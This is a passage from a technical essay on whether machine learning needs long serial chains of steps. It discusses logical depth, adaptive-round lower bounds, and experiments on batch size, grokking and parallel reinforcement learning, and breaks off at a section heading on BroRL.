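The opposite also happens. Chess programs use endgame tables that list the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. A computer builds such a table by starting from checkmate positions and working backwards one move at a time, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Afterwards the program needs only one look-up per move to play these positions perfectly, without repeating the serial computation that built the table.

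The formal definition of TC requires that a simple machine with very little memory be able to write out the circuit's wiring. Without this condition, as Liu and colleagues explain, a small circuit could hide the large computation that found it. A trained network is such a circuit. Training is the long search that finds it, and theorems about how deeply the finished network can compute don't measure that search.

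Current language models take advantage of this difference. Writing 32,768 tokens takes the 96-layer model more than three million successive layer computations. If the same text already exists, training can process all of it in one forward and one backward pass. A model can therefore learn from a written solution without working through it step by step. If nobody has written one, the model has to generate its own attempts one token at a time.

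There is one case in which depth in the finished network does carry over to training. Some networks read their input item by item and keep an internal state, each new state depending on the last. Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, argues that if every such recurrence is to be within a network's reach, neither its forward pass nor its backward pass can run fully in parallel. The proof he relies on assumes that some recurrences have no shortcut, which is close to the unproved belief behind the rest of the theory. (A running total is also a recurrence, and adding in pairs shortens it.)

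Keiblinger tested the idea with short programs full of forward jumps, where nobody can tell whether a line will run until the lines before it have run. Transformers suddenly began to fail as the programs got longer, while a single-layer LSTM, an older network that reads one item at a time, handled considerably longer ones. He adds that training may never reach a solution that the network could represent. At most, his results show that each gradient step may have to contain a long chain of serial computation, and they don't establish how many gradient steps learning needs.

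The online essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by an anonymous computer scientist, argues for the middle claim more directly. It says that discovering gravity must involve a step-by-step process, so there is a minimum number of steps in which anyone could do it. If a learner seems to skip some, either it already had some knowledge or the number wasn't the minimum. This is true, but it is equally true of adding two numbers. The middle claim is interesting only if the minimum is large, and the essay concedes that it may be quite small. It also concedes that hard problems such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities don't prove that learning has a limit, because nobody can state "discover gravity" as a problem of that kind.

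The essay's more useful idea is that a learner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere. The physicist Charles Bennett had formalized a similar idea in 1988.

### Logical depth and slow growth

Bennett wanted to measure how much computation an object bears witness to. A string of zeros looks trivial, and so does a string of coin tosses, whereas the digits of π look like the product of long work. The length of the shortest program doesn't capture this, because it is greatest for the coin tosses. Bennett's logical depth uses that program's running time instead. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, define the depth of a string x with significance b as

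depth(x) = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and that is compressible by at most b bits.

The condition on compressibility excludes programs that merely store an output that a shorter program could calculate. The fastest way to print a million digits of π is to copy them from a stored list, but a program containing that list is highly compressible, since a few lines of code could calculate the digits. The programs that count have to calculate them, which takes time. Coin tosses have no shorter description, so a program that stores them and quickly copies them out does count, and they are shallow. The zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly.

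Bennett proved that depth obeys a slow growth law. As Bennett (2012) restated it in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, a fast deterministic process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. If a trained network's weights are deep and everything the training started from was shallow, then the training must have taken a great deal of computation, and no better algorithm could have avoided it.

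The law is about computation, however, and Bennett measures depth in machine cycles, so a machine with a faster clock produces the same deep object in fewer seconds. *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* makes a similar point about physics, where the available energy limits how many operations a system can perform per second. More energy makes each step shorter but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

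In *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, the physicist Machta compares a hurricane, which forms in days, with a spiral galaxy, which takes hundreds of millions of years. The two seem about equally complex when described as whirling masses of gas. The galaxy takes longer mainly because it is so much larger that signals need millions of years to cross it, and it would be odd to say it has ten billion times as much history. Anyone who holds the strong claim has to explain why the duration of learning should be different.

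Logical depth doesn't directly support the middle claim either, because it measures total work rather than span. Machta points out that a large system may have great logical depth and still need only a short chain of parallel steps. For example, simulating a box of gas takes more operations when there are more molecules, but about the same number of parallel steps if each molecule has its own processor. He therefore proposed measuring the smallest number of parallel steps that could produce a typical state of the system. This is the serial depth of the best possible method. Nobody can be sure of having found that method, so a known training run gives only an upper limit.

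The assumption that training starts from something shallow is also doubtful. In Bennett's example, a flask of sterile nutrient will almost certainly not fill with bacteria in any reasonable time, but it fills quickly once a single bacterium is added. The bacterium already contains nearly all the depth of the culture, because copying a deep object hardly changes its depth. Human writing may play the same role in training, since it carries the results of centuries of thought and of evolution. The slow growth law allows a learner to get deep knowledge quickly from deep text.

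For a network trained on text, the relevant quantity is relative depth, which is how long it takes to get from the text to the weights by a plausible route. Bennett also defined relative depth, but nobody has worked it out for a real network. Logical depth isn't computable in general, and proving that an object is deep is possible in principle but takes exponential effort. The slow growth law gives reason to expect that building a mind from nothing would take a lot of computation, but it doesn't provide an estimate for building one from a large body of existing text.

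### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A learner may also need time because it can't choose its next question until it has the answer to the last one. An adaptive round is a stage of learning whose questions depend on the results of earlier stages. Some theorems bound the number of rounds a learner needs without any assumption about TC and P, because the learner is limited by what it has found out, however fast it calculates.

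Suppose someone hides an item at one of 1,000,000 numbered positions, and a searcher may ask whether it lies at or before a given position. With one question a round, the searcher halves the range each time and finishes in 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With 999 questions a round, the searcher narrows the positions to a block of 1,000 in the first round and finds the item within that block in the second. With 999,999 questions, one round is enough. In general, a searcher who asks q questions a round can find an item among up to (q + 1)^r positions in r rounds.

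| Rounds | Questions per round | Questions in all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |

If asking a question takes almost no resources and a round takes a year, two rounds are by far the best trade-off. Going from 20 rounds to two multiplies the number of questions by 100, while going from two to one multiplies it by another 500.

The table depends on which questions the rules allow. If the searcher may ask about any set of positions, 20 questions in a single round are enough, one for each binary digit of the item's number, so adaptivity doesn't help. It also doesn't help if the searcher may only ask whether the item is at one particular position, as with guessing a password. The searcher may then need 999,999 guesses, whether they are made all at once or one after another.

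Training a network is also a search, for weights that give a low loss, and each gradient step is an adaptive round. A standard construction shows that parallel questions can be almost useless in a search of this kind. An opponent picks k secret directions v₁, …, v_k at random in a space of d dimensions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. The learner has to find the lowest point, within a distance of 1 from the centre, of the surface

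f(x) = the largest of the k numbers vᵢ·x − iδ, for i from 1 to k

where δ is a small fixed number. The surface is convex, which means that it curves upwards like a bowl and has no false bottoms, but it consists of flat pieces that meet in sharp creases. In each round the learner names any number of points and receives the height and slope at each one. The slope at a point is the secret direction belonging to whichever piece is highest there.

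In a space with very many dimensions, a point chosen without knowledge of a direction is almost certain to lie nearly at right angles to it, so vᵢ·x is close to zero. In the first round this is true of all the secret directions. The term −iδ then makes piece 1 the highest at every point the learner has named, and every answer is v₁. In the second round, the learner can use v₁ to choose points where piece 1 is no longer the highest, but piece 2 is the highest there, so the answers reveal only v₂. Each round reveals at most one new direction. The lowest point has a height of about −1/√k, and getting near it requires moving against all k directions at once.

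With 100 secret directions, two billion dimensions, δ = 0.0005 and a trillion questions per round, the learner is still at least 0.05 above the minimum after 99 rounds, except with negligible probability. Ordinary gradient descent, with one question per round, is certain to come within 0.05 of the minimum in 400 rounds. A trillion times as many questions per round can therefore save at most three quarters of the rounds. This is the clearest mathematical support for the middle claim, because the learner has unlimited computing power and still has to wait for one answer before it can ask the next useful question.

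The conditions matter a good deal. The space must have far more dimensions than the learner has rounds. In two dimensions, a grid of fewer than 2,000 points would get within 0.05 of the bottom in a single round. The creases matter too. If the surface is a perfectly smooth quadratic bowl, its slope at x is Ax − b for some fixed table of numbers A and list b. A learner that asks for the slope at d + 1 suitable points can work out A and b, and then calculate the lowest point directly. That takes one round of questions, and solving the equations is itself a problem in TC. Gradient descent on the same bowl may need thousands of steps if the bowl is long and narrow. (With a billion dimensions, A has a billion billion entries, so the one-round method is of no practical use there.)

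The theorem shows that parallel queries cannot always replace successive ones, but its construction differs from the training of a real network. A real network's loss is not convex, and no adversary chooses it. Its gradients are also estimated from samples, so using more examples in a step reduces error, an effect the construction leaves out. Experiments with different batch sizes are needed to measure how far parallel queries can replace successive ones for a given network.

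Other problems need hardly any rounds. Suppose a million patients need one of two treatments, each with a fixed but unknown chance of success. A doctor who sees each patient's result before treating the next can adjust after every patient, while one who treats patients in batches can adjust only after a whole batch is over. Statisticians call the batched version a batched bandit problem, and they measure how many fewer successes a strategy produces than giving everyone the better treatment would.

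With two batches, the trial might split the first 10,000 patients evenly and give everyone else the treatment that did better. The first batch can't cost more than 10,000 successes. A comparison of that size detects differences down to about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so if the trial does pick the worse treatment, the difference is probably no more than that, and the remaining patients lose roughly 10,000 successes at most. Further batches allow the trial to start smaller and extend the comparison only if the result is still in doubt. With M batches and T patients, the best choice of batch sizes brings the worst-case loss down to about

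T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Worst-case loss among 1,000,000 patients, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| A new decision after every patient | 1,000 |

No method can do much better than the last row. If the treatments' success rates differ by only 0.001, even a million patients are barely enough to tell which is better, and choosing the worse one means 1,000 fewer successes. Five rounds therefore come within about a quarter of what a million rounds could achieve.

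This guarantee is for the hardest case, where the treatments are nearly equal. If one is far better, a fully adaptive doctor notices after a few dozen patients, while the five-batch trial is committed to a first batch of about 1,250. The calculation also assumes that patients' results are independent and that each treatment's chance of success stays the same.

Most importantly, the two treatments in the trial are known from the start. Later rounds repeat the original comparison with more patients, so every question could have been asked at the beginning. In the creased bowl, each answer reveals a direction that the learner needs before it can ask anything new. Learning which of several known methods works best is like the trial, but the step from multiplication to exponentiation may be more like the bowl. If a subject contained a hundred such steps, five rounds would not be enough, however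 many copies of the learner took part.

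## Training experiments that replace steps with larger batches

Engineers have to measure how many gradient steps a real network could save, because the theorems apply only to invented surfaces. They train the same network several times with different batch sizes, stop each run at the same loss, and count the steps. If doubling the batch halves the number of steps, parallel computation has replaced half the serial steps without processing more examples in total. If the number of steps stays the same, the extra examples were wasted.

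### Why larger batches help, and why the help ends

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the average gradient over all possible examples. Suppose that this average is 1 for one weight, and that the gradients from single examples follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 10. A learner that uses one example per step moves the weight the wrong way 46% of the time. Averaging over B examples divides the standard deviation by the square root of B. With 100 examples it is 1, and the weight moves the wrong way 16% of the time. With 10,000 examples it is 0.1, and the direction is practically certain to be right. Using a million examples would take a hundred times as much computation and barely change the step.

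Even an exact gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights. The slope changes as the weights move, so a step that is too long overshoots the low point and may end at a higher loss than it began. Beyond a certain batch size, the gradient is nearly exact, but training still has to recompute it after each short step.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. If the learner takes a step of size ε along the estimated gradient, the expected change in the loss is roughly

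−ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where G is the true gradient, H is the curvature (how the gradient changes as the weights move) and Σ is the scatter among the gradients of single examples. The first term is the progress from going downhill. The other two are the losses from curvature and from noise, and a larger batch reduces only the noise. With the best choice of ε, the improvement from one step is

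largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG).

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. In the example with one weight, it is 10²/1², or 100. A batch of that size achieves half the improvement of an infinitely large one.

If the same relation holds on average over a whole run, the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss are

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

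E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps training takes with an unlimited batch size, E_min is the number of examples it takes with a very small one, and the critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min. The table shows an example where S_min is 10,000 steps and B_crit is a million tokens.

| Batch size (tokens) | Gradient steps | Tokens in all |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
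| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |
| 100 million | 10,100 | 1.01 trillion |

At the critical batch size, a training run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. At ten times that size, it takes 1.1 times the minimum steps and 11 times the minimum data. If the critical size is a million tokens, increasing the batch from there to 100 million would take about fifty times as much data and only cut the number of steps by about half.

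McCandlish and colleagues compared the formula with training runs on tasks from reading handwritten digits to playing video games, and it fitted most of them well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers to at least 10 million observations for the team game Dota 2. It also typically grew at least tenfold during a run. As the network improves, the average gradient shrinks while the variation among the examples' gradients stays about the same, so the network needs more examples to estimate which direction reduces its error. A network can therefore use much more parallel computation late in training than at the start.

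The derivation finds the best next step, but a series of best next steps isn't always the best route. McCandlish and colleagues list this among their caveats, and note that if noise helps the learner during training, the useful batch size is smaller than the formula implies.

*Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018), from Google Brain, reported a much larger set of measurements, taken from 168,160 models trained on 35 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm. The team tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of a step, separately for each batch size. In every combination, larger batches first reduced the number of steps in proportion, then by less and less, and finally not at all. The middle claim predicts this kind of minimum. But the position of the minimum varied widely between combinations, and it depended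 more on the network and the training algorithm than on the data. The minimum therefore applies to a particular way of learning a task and may not apply to the task itself.

### More data still means more steps

Language models and their batches have since grown by several orders of magnitude. If the critical batch size grew in proportion to the data, a laboratory with enough chips could train on a thousand times as much text in the same number of steps. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, 2024) measured how fast it grows by training models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on web text.

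They processed the largest batches in portions and measured training length in updates rather than hours. A large-batch run could therefore take as many hours as a small-batch one, and any difference in the result came from the number of updates. They used a stricter definition of the critical batch size: the largest batch that reaches the target loss with at most 20% more data than a small batch would need. By the formulas above, that is about a fifth of B_crit, and a run at that size still takes six times the minimum number of steps.

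When the model and the data grew together, at about 20 tokens per weight, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47th power of the model's size. Zhang and colleagues then separated the two. They took a model of 302 million weights and varied the data from about a quarter of the usual amount to four times as much, and the critical batch size grew to a similar degree. When they kept the data at 3 billion tokens and varied the model, the exponent dropped to 0.087. The amount of data was therefore responsible for nearly all the growth. Their fit for joint growth, at about 20 tokens per weight, then amounts to a law in terms of data:

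B ≈ 23 × D^0.47

with D in millions of tokens and B in sequences of 512 tokens.

Since 100^0.47 is about 8.7, a hundred times as much data allows a batch about 9 times as large. The number of steps is the data divided by the batch size, so it still grows about 11 times. With ten thousand times the data, the batch grows 76 times and the number of serial steps grows 132 times. Parallel hardware can therefore absorb slightly less than half of the increase in data, measured in orders of magnitude.

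Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for an exponent of this size. They proved that in a simple model of learning, linear regression with infinitely many dimensions, the critical batch size grows as the amount of data raised to a power between 0 and ½ when noise is the main source of error. More data makes a lower error possible, but reaching it requires reducing noise that was tolerable before, which larger batches can do. The learner also has to move further along the directions in which the loss surface is nearly flat, and averaging over more examples doesn't shorten that distance.

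Other researchers have fitted different exponents. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, lists values from 0.383 to 0.688, and obtained 0.566 from 246 training runs by another team. Under the listed exponents, training on a hundred times the data would take between 4 and 17 times as many steps, and about 7 times as many under Schaipp's own value. His exponents describe the optimal batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, which may differ from the critical batch size. The 2018 formula wrongly implies that a batch of one example always makes the best use of data. In practice, the best batch size grows with the amount of data.

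Schaipp replaced that formula with a law for the loss itself:

loss = e + a/N^α + b/M^β + c/K^γ

where N is the number of weights, M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps and the small letters are fitted constants. If M becomes infinite, the third term vanishes but c/K^γ remains, and only more steps can reduce it. The reverse is also true. With a small fixed batch, b/M^β remains however many steps the learner takes. This looks like the middle claim written as an equation, but Schaipp chose the form of the law before fitting it, so the separate term for steps is an assumption that fits the data well and not something the data proved. He also points out that on the main dataset e came out at about zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly. The constants are therefore a poor guide far outside the range of the experiments.

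DeepSeek's V4-Pro is far outside that range. For its 33 trillion training tokens, Schaipp's law gives an optimal batch of about 30 million tokens, and the law from Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch of about 40 million. DeepSeek used batches of up to 94.4 million. Either the company accepted wasting some data to finish sooner, or its model could train efficiently with larger batches than the small models in the experiments could.

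### Starting small and growing the batch

If early training can use only small batches and later training can use large ones, a fixed batch size is wrong for most of the run. Developers of large models have long worked on this assumption. *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (Lau, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI raised the batch size for GPT-3 from 32,000 tokens to 3.2 million over the first few billion tokens. Meta started the largest Llama 3 model at 4 million tokens per batch, soon went to 8 million, and used 16 million for most of its 15 trillion tokens. This schedule comes to about 1.1 million steps, compared with 3.75 million at the initial batch size. But the developers chose such schedules largely by rule of thumb, and a single large run doesn't show what another schedule would have produced.

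In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with OLMo, a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are public. They first measured the critical batch size at many points during training. At each point, they started several branches from a saved version of the model, trained each with a different batch size on 2 billion more tokens, and looked for the largest batch whose loss was no more than 0.01 worse than the others. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The curves were similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

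They then trained the smaller model from scratch three times, each on about 658 billion tokens. One run used 1,024 documents per batch throughout, another used 4,096 throughout, and the third started at 1,024 and doubled the batch at 168 billion and again at 503 billion tokens. The learning rate fell to zero in a separate stage over the last 50 billion tokens.

| Documents per batch | Gradient steps (approximate) | Loss before the final stage | Final loss | Final loss on answers to test questions |
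|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 157,000 | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 89,000 | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 | 39,000 | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 1.019 |

The growing batch saved 43% of the steps and ended with a slightly lower loss than the small batch. The fixed large batch saved 75%, and its final loss was less than 0.1% higher than the small batch's. On this evidence, most of the steps in an ordinary training run are replaceable. The last column, which measures how well the model predicts the correct answers to questions on subjects such as science, gives some reason for caution, because the models that took more steps did better. There was only one run of each kind and the differences are small, so this may be due to chance, and Merrill and colleagues warn that such effects are hard to measure precisely. But we would expect the same pattern if models learned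 something from the extra steps that barely affects the average loss.

Merrill and colleagues also found that the gradient noise scale underestimated the measured critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, so it is not a safe guide for language models. The 2018 derivation assumes that training moves the weights straight along the gradient, while most language models use the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The levelling-off they observed is also hard to reconcile with a critical batch size that keeps growing as a power of the data. If the critical batch size does level off, doubling the data beyond that point doubles the number of steps. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether their curve is consistent with the power law.

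The learning rate schedule matters too. Many laboratories now raise the rate briefly, hold it constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with up to a billion weights at a constant rate and found that the curves for different batch sizes cross. The smaller batch at first needs less data to reach a given loss, as the old formula predicts, but later the larger batch needs less. This is probably because, at a constant rate, the noise from small batches keeps the weights bouncing around a low point instead of settling into it. Their new formula keeps the old one's minimum number of steps and adds a minimum batch size for reaching a given loss.

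Zhou and colleagues also tested a schedule that raised the batch size from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and then 6 million, with an increase every 125 billion tokens. It gave a lower loss than a fixed batch of 4 million tokens, but it also takes more steps, about 140,000 over the first 500 billion tokens compared with 125,000. The result supports growing the batch, but it doesn't show that a growing batch can achieve more with fewer steps.

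### Optimizers that need fewer steps

The minimum number of steps in all these experiments depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, and a better optimizer can lower it. Suppose the loss surface is a long, narrow valley, with curvature 100 across it and 1 along it. The learner has an exact gradient, so a larger batch would not help. With plain gradient descent, a step size of 0.01 takes the learner to the middle of the valley in one step, but each step covers only 1% of the remaining distance along it. Getting 99% of the way takes 458 steps. With a much larger step size, the learner would overshoot the middle and end up farther up the walls after each step.

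Momentum adds a share of the previous movement to each new one, so the learner gathers speed along the valley while the swings across it cancel out. This reduces the count to a few dozen steps. A method that measures the curvature and divides by it reaches the bottom in one step, because it moves a hundred times further along the valley than across it for the same slope. Gauss-Newton methods estimate the curvature of a network's loss from how sensitive its outputs are to each weight. As with the smooth bowl, the full table of curvatures is far too large for a big network, so practical methods approximate it. Muon, a newer optimizer, uses a correction that takes less computation. It treats each layer's update as a table of numbers and rescales it so that its independent directions have about the same strength, which stops a few steep ones from dominating.

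Since B_crit is E_min/S_min, an optimizer that cuts the minimum number of steps to a tenth without needing more data makes the critical batch size ten times larger. A better update rule helps little while the batch is small, because noise is then the main obstacle. Consistent with this, Shallue and colleagues found that training with momentum could use much larger batches than plain gradient descent. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, switching momentum off made little difference with batches of 64 sequences, but the difference grew with batch size.

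So the minimum step counts in the experiments, like V4-Pro's 350,000 steps, are upper limits on the serial depth that learning needs. If a loss surface were perfectly quadratic, an optimizer that used both its slope and its curvature could reach the minimum in one step. But a network's loss surface isn't quadratic, and its curvature changes as the weights move. Using curvature lets an optimizer take longer steps, but it still has to measure the surface again after each one. Nobody has shown how many steps the best possible optimizer would need.

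### Whether more steps generalize better

A network that predicts its training examples well may still do badly on new ones. The middle claim would gain support if runs with many small steps generalized better than runs with a few large ones, even at the same training loss.

Early experiments suggested that batch size affects how well a network generalizes. Keskar and colleagues argued in 2016 that small batches lead to flat minima, where a small change in the weights hardly affects the loss, while large batches lead to sharp ones, where it affects the loss a lot. A flat minimum should generalize better because new examples shift the loss surface slightly, and near a sharp minimum even a slight shift can change the loss a lot. The noise in small batches could explain the difference, since it would push the weights out of a sharp minimum more easily than out of a flat one.

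A simpler explanation is that the large-batch runs stopped too soon. If a network goes through 50,000 pictures a hundred times, batches of 100 give it 50,000 updates, while batches of 5,000 give it only 1,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proposes training for more updates. If this explanation is right, the number of updates matters rather than the noise, which supports the middle claim and makes large batches less promising as a way to save time.

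Shallue and colleagues found no evidence in their 168,160 models that larger batches make networks worse on new examples. They traced much of the earlier disagreement to how researchers had set the learning rate and the length of training. If a researcher tunes these for a small batch and reuses them for a large one, the large batch does worse largely because the settings don't suit it. However, they added that large batches might need extra regularization, meaning techniques that discourage a network from memorizing its examples. Lau and colleagues still show a clear gap between batch sizes in a language model with 61 million weights, and describe the gap as typical of large-batch training without heavy tuning of other settings.

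The dispute depends on whether the data repeats. A language model trained in one pass over a huge body of text rarely gets the same example twice, so it has little opportunity to memorize. If good text runs short, developers will have to train models on the same text repeatedly. Sewon Min studied this case in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, published in October 2026, by training models repeatedly on the same billion tokens and tuning the number of passes and other settings for each batch size.

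For all three model sizes, the loss on unseen text was lowest with batches of about 64 sequences, or 262,144 tokens, and higher with smaller or larger batches. With that batch size, the largest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, reached a loss of 2.977 after 20 passes, or about 76,000 steps. With batches of 512 sequences, its lowest loss was 3.124, after 8 passes and about 3,800 steps. Further passes raised the loss on unseen text, although the loss on the training text eventually fell below that of the small-batch run. The large-batch run had therefore learned its training text thoroughly, so its higher loss on unseen text can't be due to a lack of updates. Min thinks that the noise from small batches acts as regularization. Batches of 16 sequences also led to memorization, with four times as many steps per pass as batches of 64, so taking more steps didn't always help.

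If the small steps help by preventing memorization, other ways of preventing it should partly replace them, and they did. Min repacked the documents into new sequences on every pass, made the model use one table of word representations for both input and output, and penalized large numbers in that table. The best loss fell from 3.124 to 3.030 with the large batch and from 2.977 to 2.946 with the small one. The gap between them shrank by over 40% but didn't close. Min also tried adding artificial noise to large batches and letting several copies of the model train separately between merges, but found no clear and consistent improvement. These results are the best evidence so far that a long chain of small updates does something that a short chain of large ones doesn't, though the models and datasets were tiny by current standards.

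Such a chain could take a very long time to run. For a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text, Min's fitted curves put the best result at about 214 passes over the text with batches of 1,536 sequences, or 340 million steps. At an optimistic 2.1 seconds per step, that would take 22.6 years on 6,144 chips, and more chips would help only if they made each step faster. Min calls the figure illustrative because it extrapolates from models about fifty times smaller and from thousands of times less text. But the experiments themselves showed the same trade-off between batch size and number of steps. The 1.5-billion-weight model did best with a large batch on 64 chips when limited to 8,000 steps, but with a smaller batch on 16 chips when allowed 32,000. Laboratories that use every chip they have may therefore end up with a worse model.

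### Understanding that comes long after memorization

Small networks sometimes show a more dramatic benefit from extra steps, known as grokking. A typical experiment uses addition modulo 97, in which 50 + 60 is 13 because the count starts again at 97. The network trains on perhaps half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gets all of these right but fails on the rest, as if it had learned the training pairs by heart. If training continues, nothing seems to happen for a long time. Then, sometimes after hundreds of times as many steps as it needed to learn the training pairs, the network starts to get the unseen pairs right, and soon gets nearly all of them.

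No new examples arrive during the long wait, so the extra steps must be responsible. Someone who had stopped the run when the training loss reached zero would have concluded that the network couldn't learn addition. Grokking is therefore a good example of the middle claim, and it shows why stopping every run at the same training loss can be misleading.

The length of the wait can vary, however. In the usual explanation, the network can fit the training pairs with either a memorized list or a general rule, and the rule needs smaller weights. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This gradually removes the list and leaves the rule, at a speed that depends on the learning rate multiplied by the strength of the decay. If the product is 0.001, a weight that the examples don't help maintain halves in 693 steps, compared with 6,931 steps if the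 product is 0.0001.

Much of the delay therefore comes from the settings. Stronger weight decay can shorten it, within limits, and so can smaller initial weights or training on a larger share of the table. Some researchers have also shortened it by amplifying the part of the gradient that stays the same from step to step, which presumably points towards the rule. These changes can make many of the steps unnecessary, but a larger batch can't replace those steps, because grokking also occurs when every step uses all the training pairs.

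## Reinforcement learning experiments that compare longer runs with more parallel attempts

The batch-size experiments on text and pictures used data that existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the learner generates part of its own training data, and each update changes the model that will make the next attempts, as the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

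In reinforcement learning, the batch b(n) records what the model with weights w(n) did, so it can't be collected until the previous update is finished. A larger batch shows more accurately how the current model behaves, but it contains few examples of what only a better model would do.

Suppose a model has to learn three tricks, each of which it uses by chance in 1% of its attempts, and a single success is enough to make a trick reliable. The first problem requires one trick, the second requires that trick and another, and the third requires all three. If the model is updated after each problem, it needs about 100 attempts per problem, or 300 over three rounds. A model that goes straight to the third problem succeeds about once in a million attempts. But if there were a separate problem for each trick, the model could learn all three in one round of about 300 attempts. How much parallel attempts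 can achieve depends on whether the task can be split into parts that the model can sometimes solve before training.

### Thousands of simulated copies

Simulators let researchers collect experience in parallel on a very large scale. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, went through thousands of years of play in months. AlphaZero, which trained by self-play for hours, is another example. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues taught simulated legged robots to walk in minutes by running thousands of copies at once. Four thousand copies collect almost three days of practice in one minute, even if the simulator runs no faster than real time.

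These results show that such skills don't need years of wall-clock time. They are weaker evidence about serial depth, because the thousands of years of play are a total over many short games, and nobody trained a single copy for thousands of years to see whether it would have learned more or less. The programs also updated their weights many times in succession, so parallel play replaced only part of the serial process.

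Adding copies eventually brings little new information. Suppose four thousand robots follow the same policy (the rule that chooses their movements), and it makes them fall on the second stride. The batch then contains four thousand similar falls and no data about the third stride. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this explanation for the diminishing returns researchers saw when they ran PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on tens of thousands of copies.

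A simulator offers ways around this. Engineers can start some robots halfway up a flight of stairs, so that the robots practise climbing before they can reliably get that far. Engineers can also make the copies behave differently. N identical agents collect data N times as fast as one, and *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025) examines whether specialized agents could do better. Its method reduces duplication by rewarding the agents for collectively covering a wide range of situations, and it gave promising results against groups of identical agents.

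At smaller scales, adding copies can be better than running each one for longer. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, trained PPO on ten Atari video games for 100 million moves each. Between rounds of training, they ran either eight copies of a game for 128 moves each or 128 copies for eight moves each. Both arrangements gave 1,024 moves per round and about 98,000 rounds, but each copy played 12.5 million successive moves with eight copies and about 780,000 with 128. The 128-copy arrangement got higher scores and covered a wider variety of situations.

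Mayor and colleagues also enlarged the batch by adding copies while keeping the total number of moves the same. Scores rose despite fewer rounds of training. In these games, shortening either the chain of moves or the chain of updates could produce a better player. But the comparison started from only eight copies, so it doesn't contradict the diminishing returns at ten thousand.

### ProRL and the gains from thousands of steps

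Language models allow a closer comparison between longer runs and runs with more parallel attempts, because researchers can vary how many attempts the model makes at each problem. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

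A long run can stall because the model tends to settle on a narrow range of answers as it trains, which researchers call entropy collapse. Its attempts become so alike that comparing them gives little guidance. More steps then add little, even if there is plenty left to learn.

NVIDIA tackled this problem in a project called ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. Its report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. The run took about 16,000 chip-hours on 32 chips, or roughly three weeks. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, which helped preserve variety but also limited its improvement. When progress stalled, the researchers therefore replaced the reference copy with a more recent one and restarted the optimizer. The final model was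 14.7 points more accurate than the original in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

Over the run's eight stages, the researchers added new data, penalized answers that never ended, allowed longer answers, and temporarily doubled the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 32. The results show that a model can keep improving through a long run if people intervene when it stalls. Because the researchers changed these things as well as the run's length, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the number of steps.

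### BroRL's 512 attempts per problem

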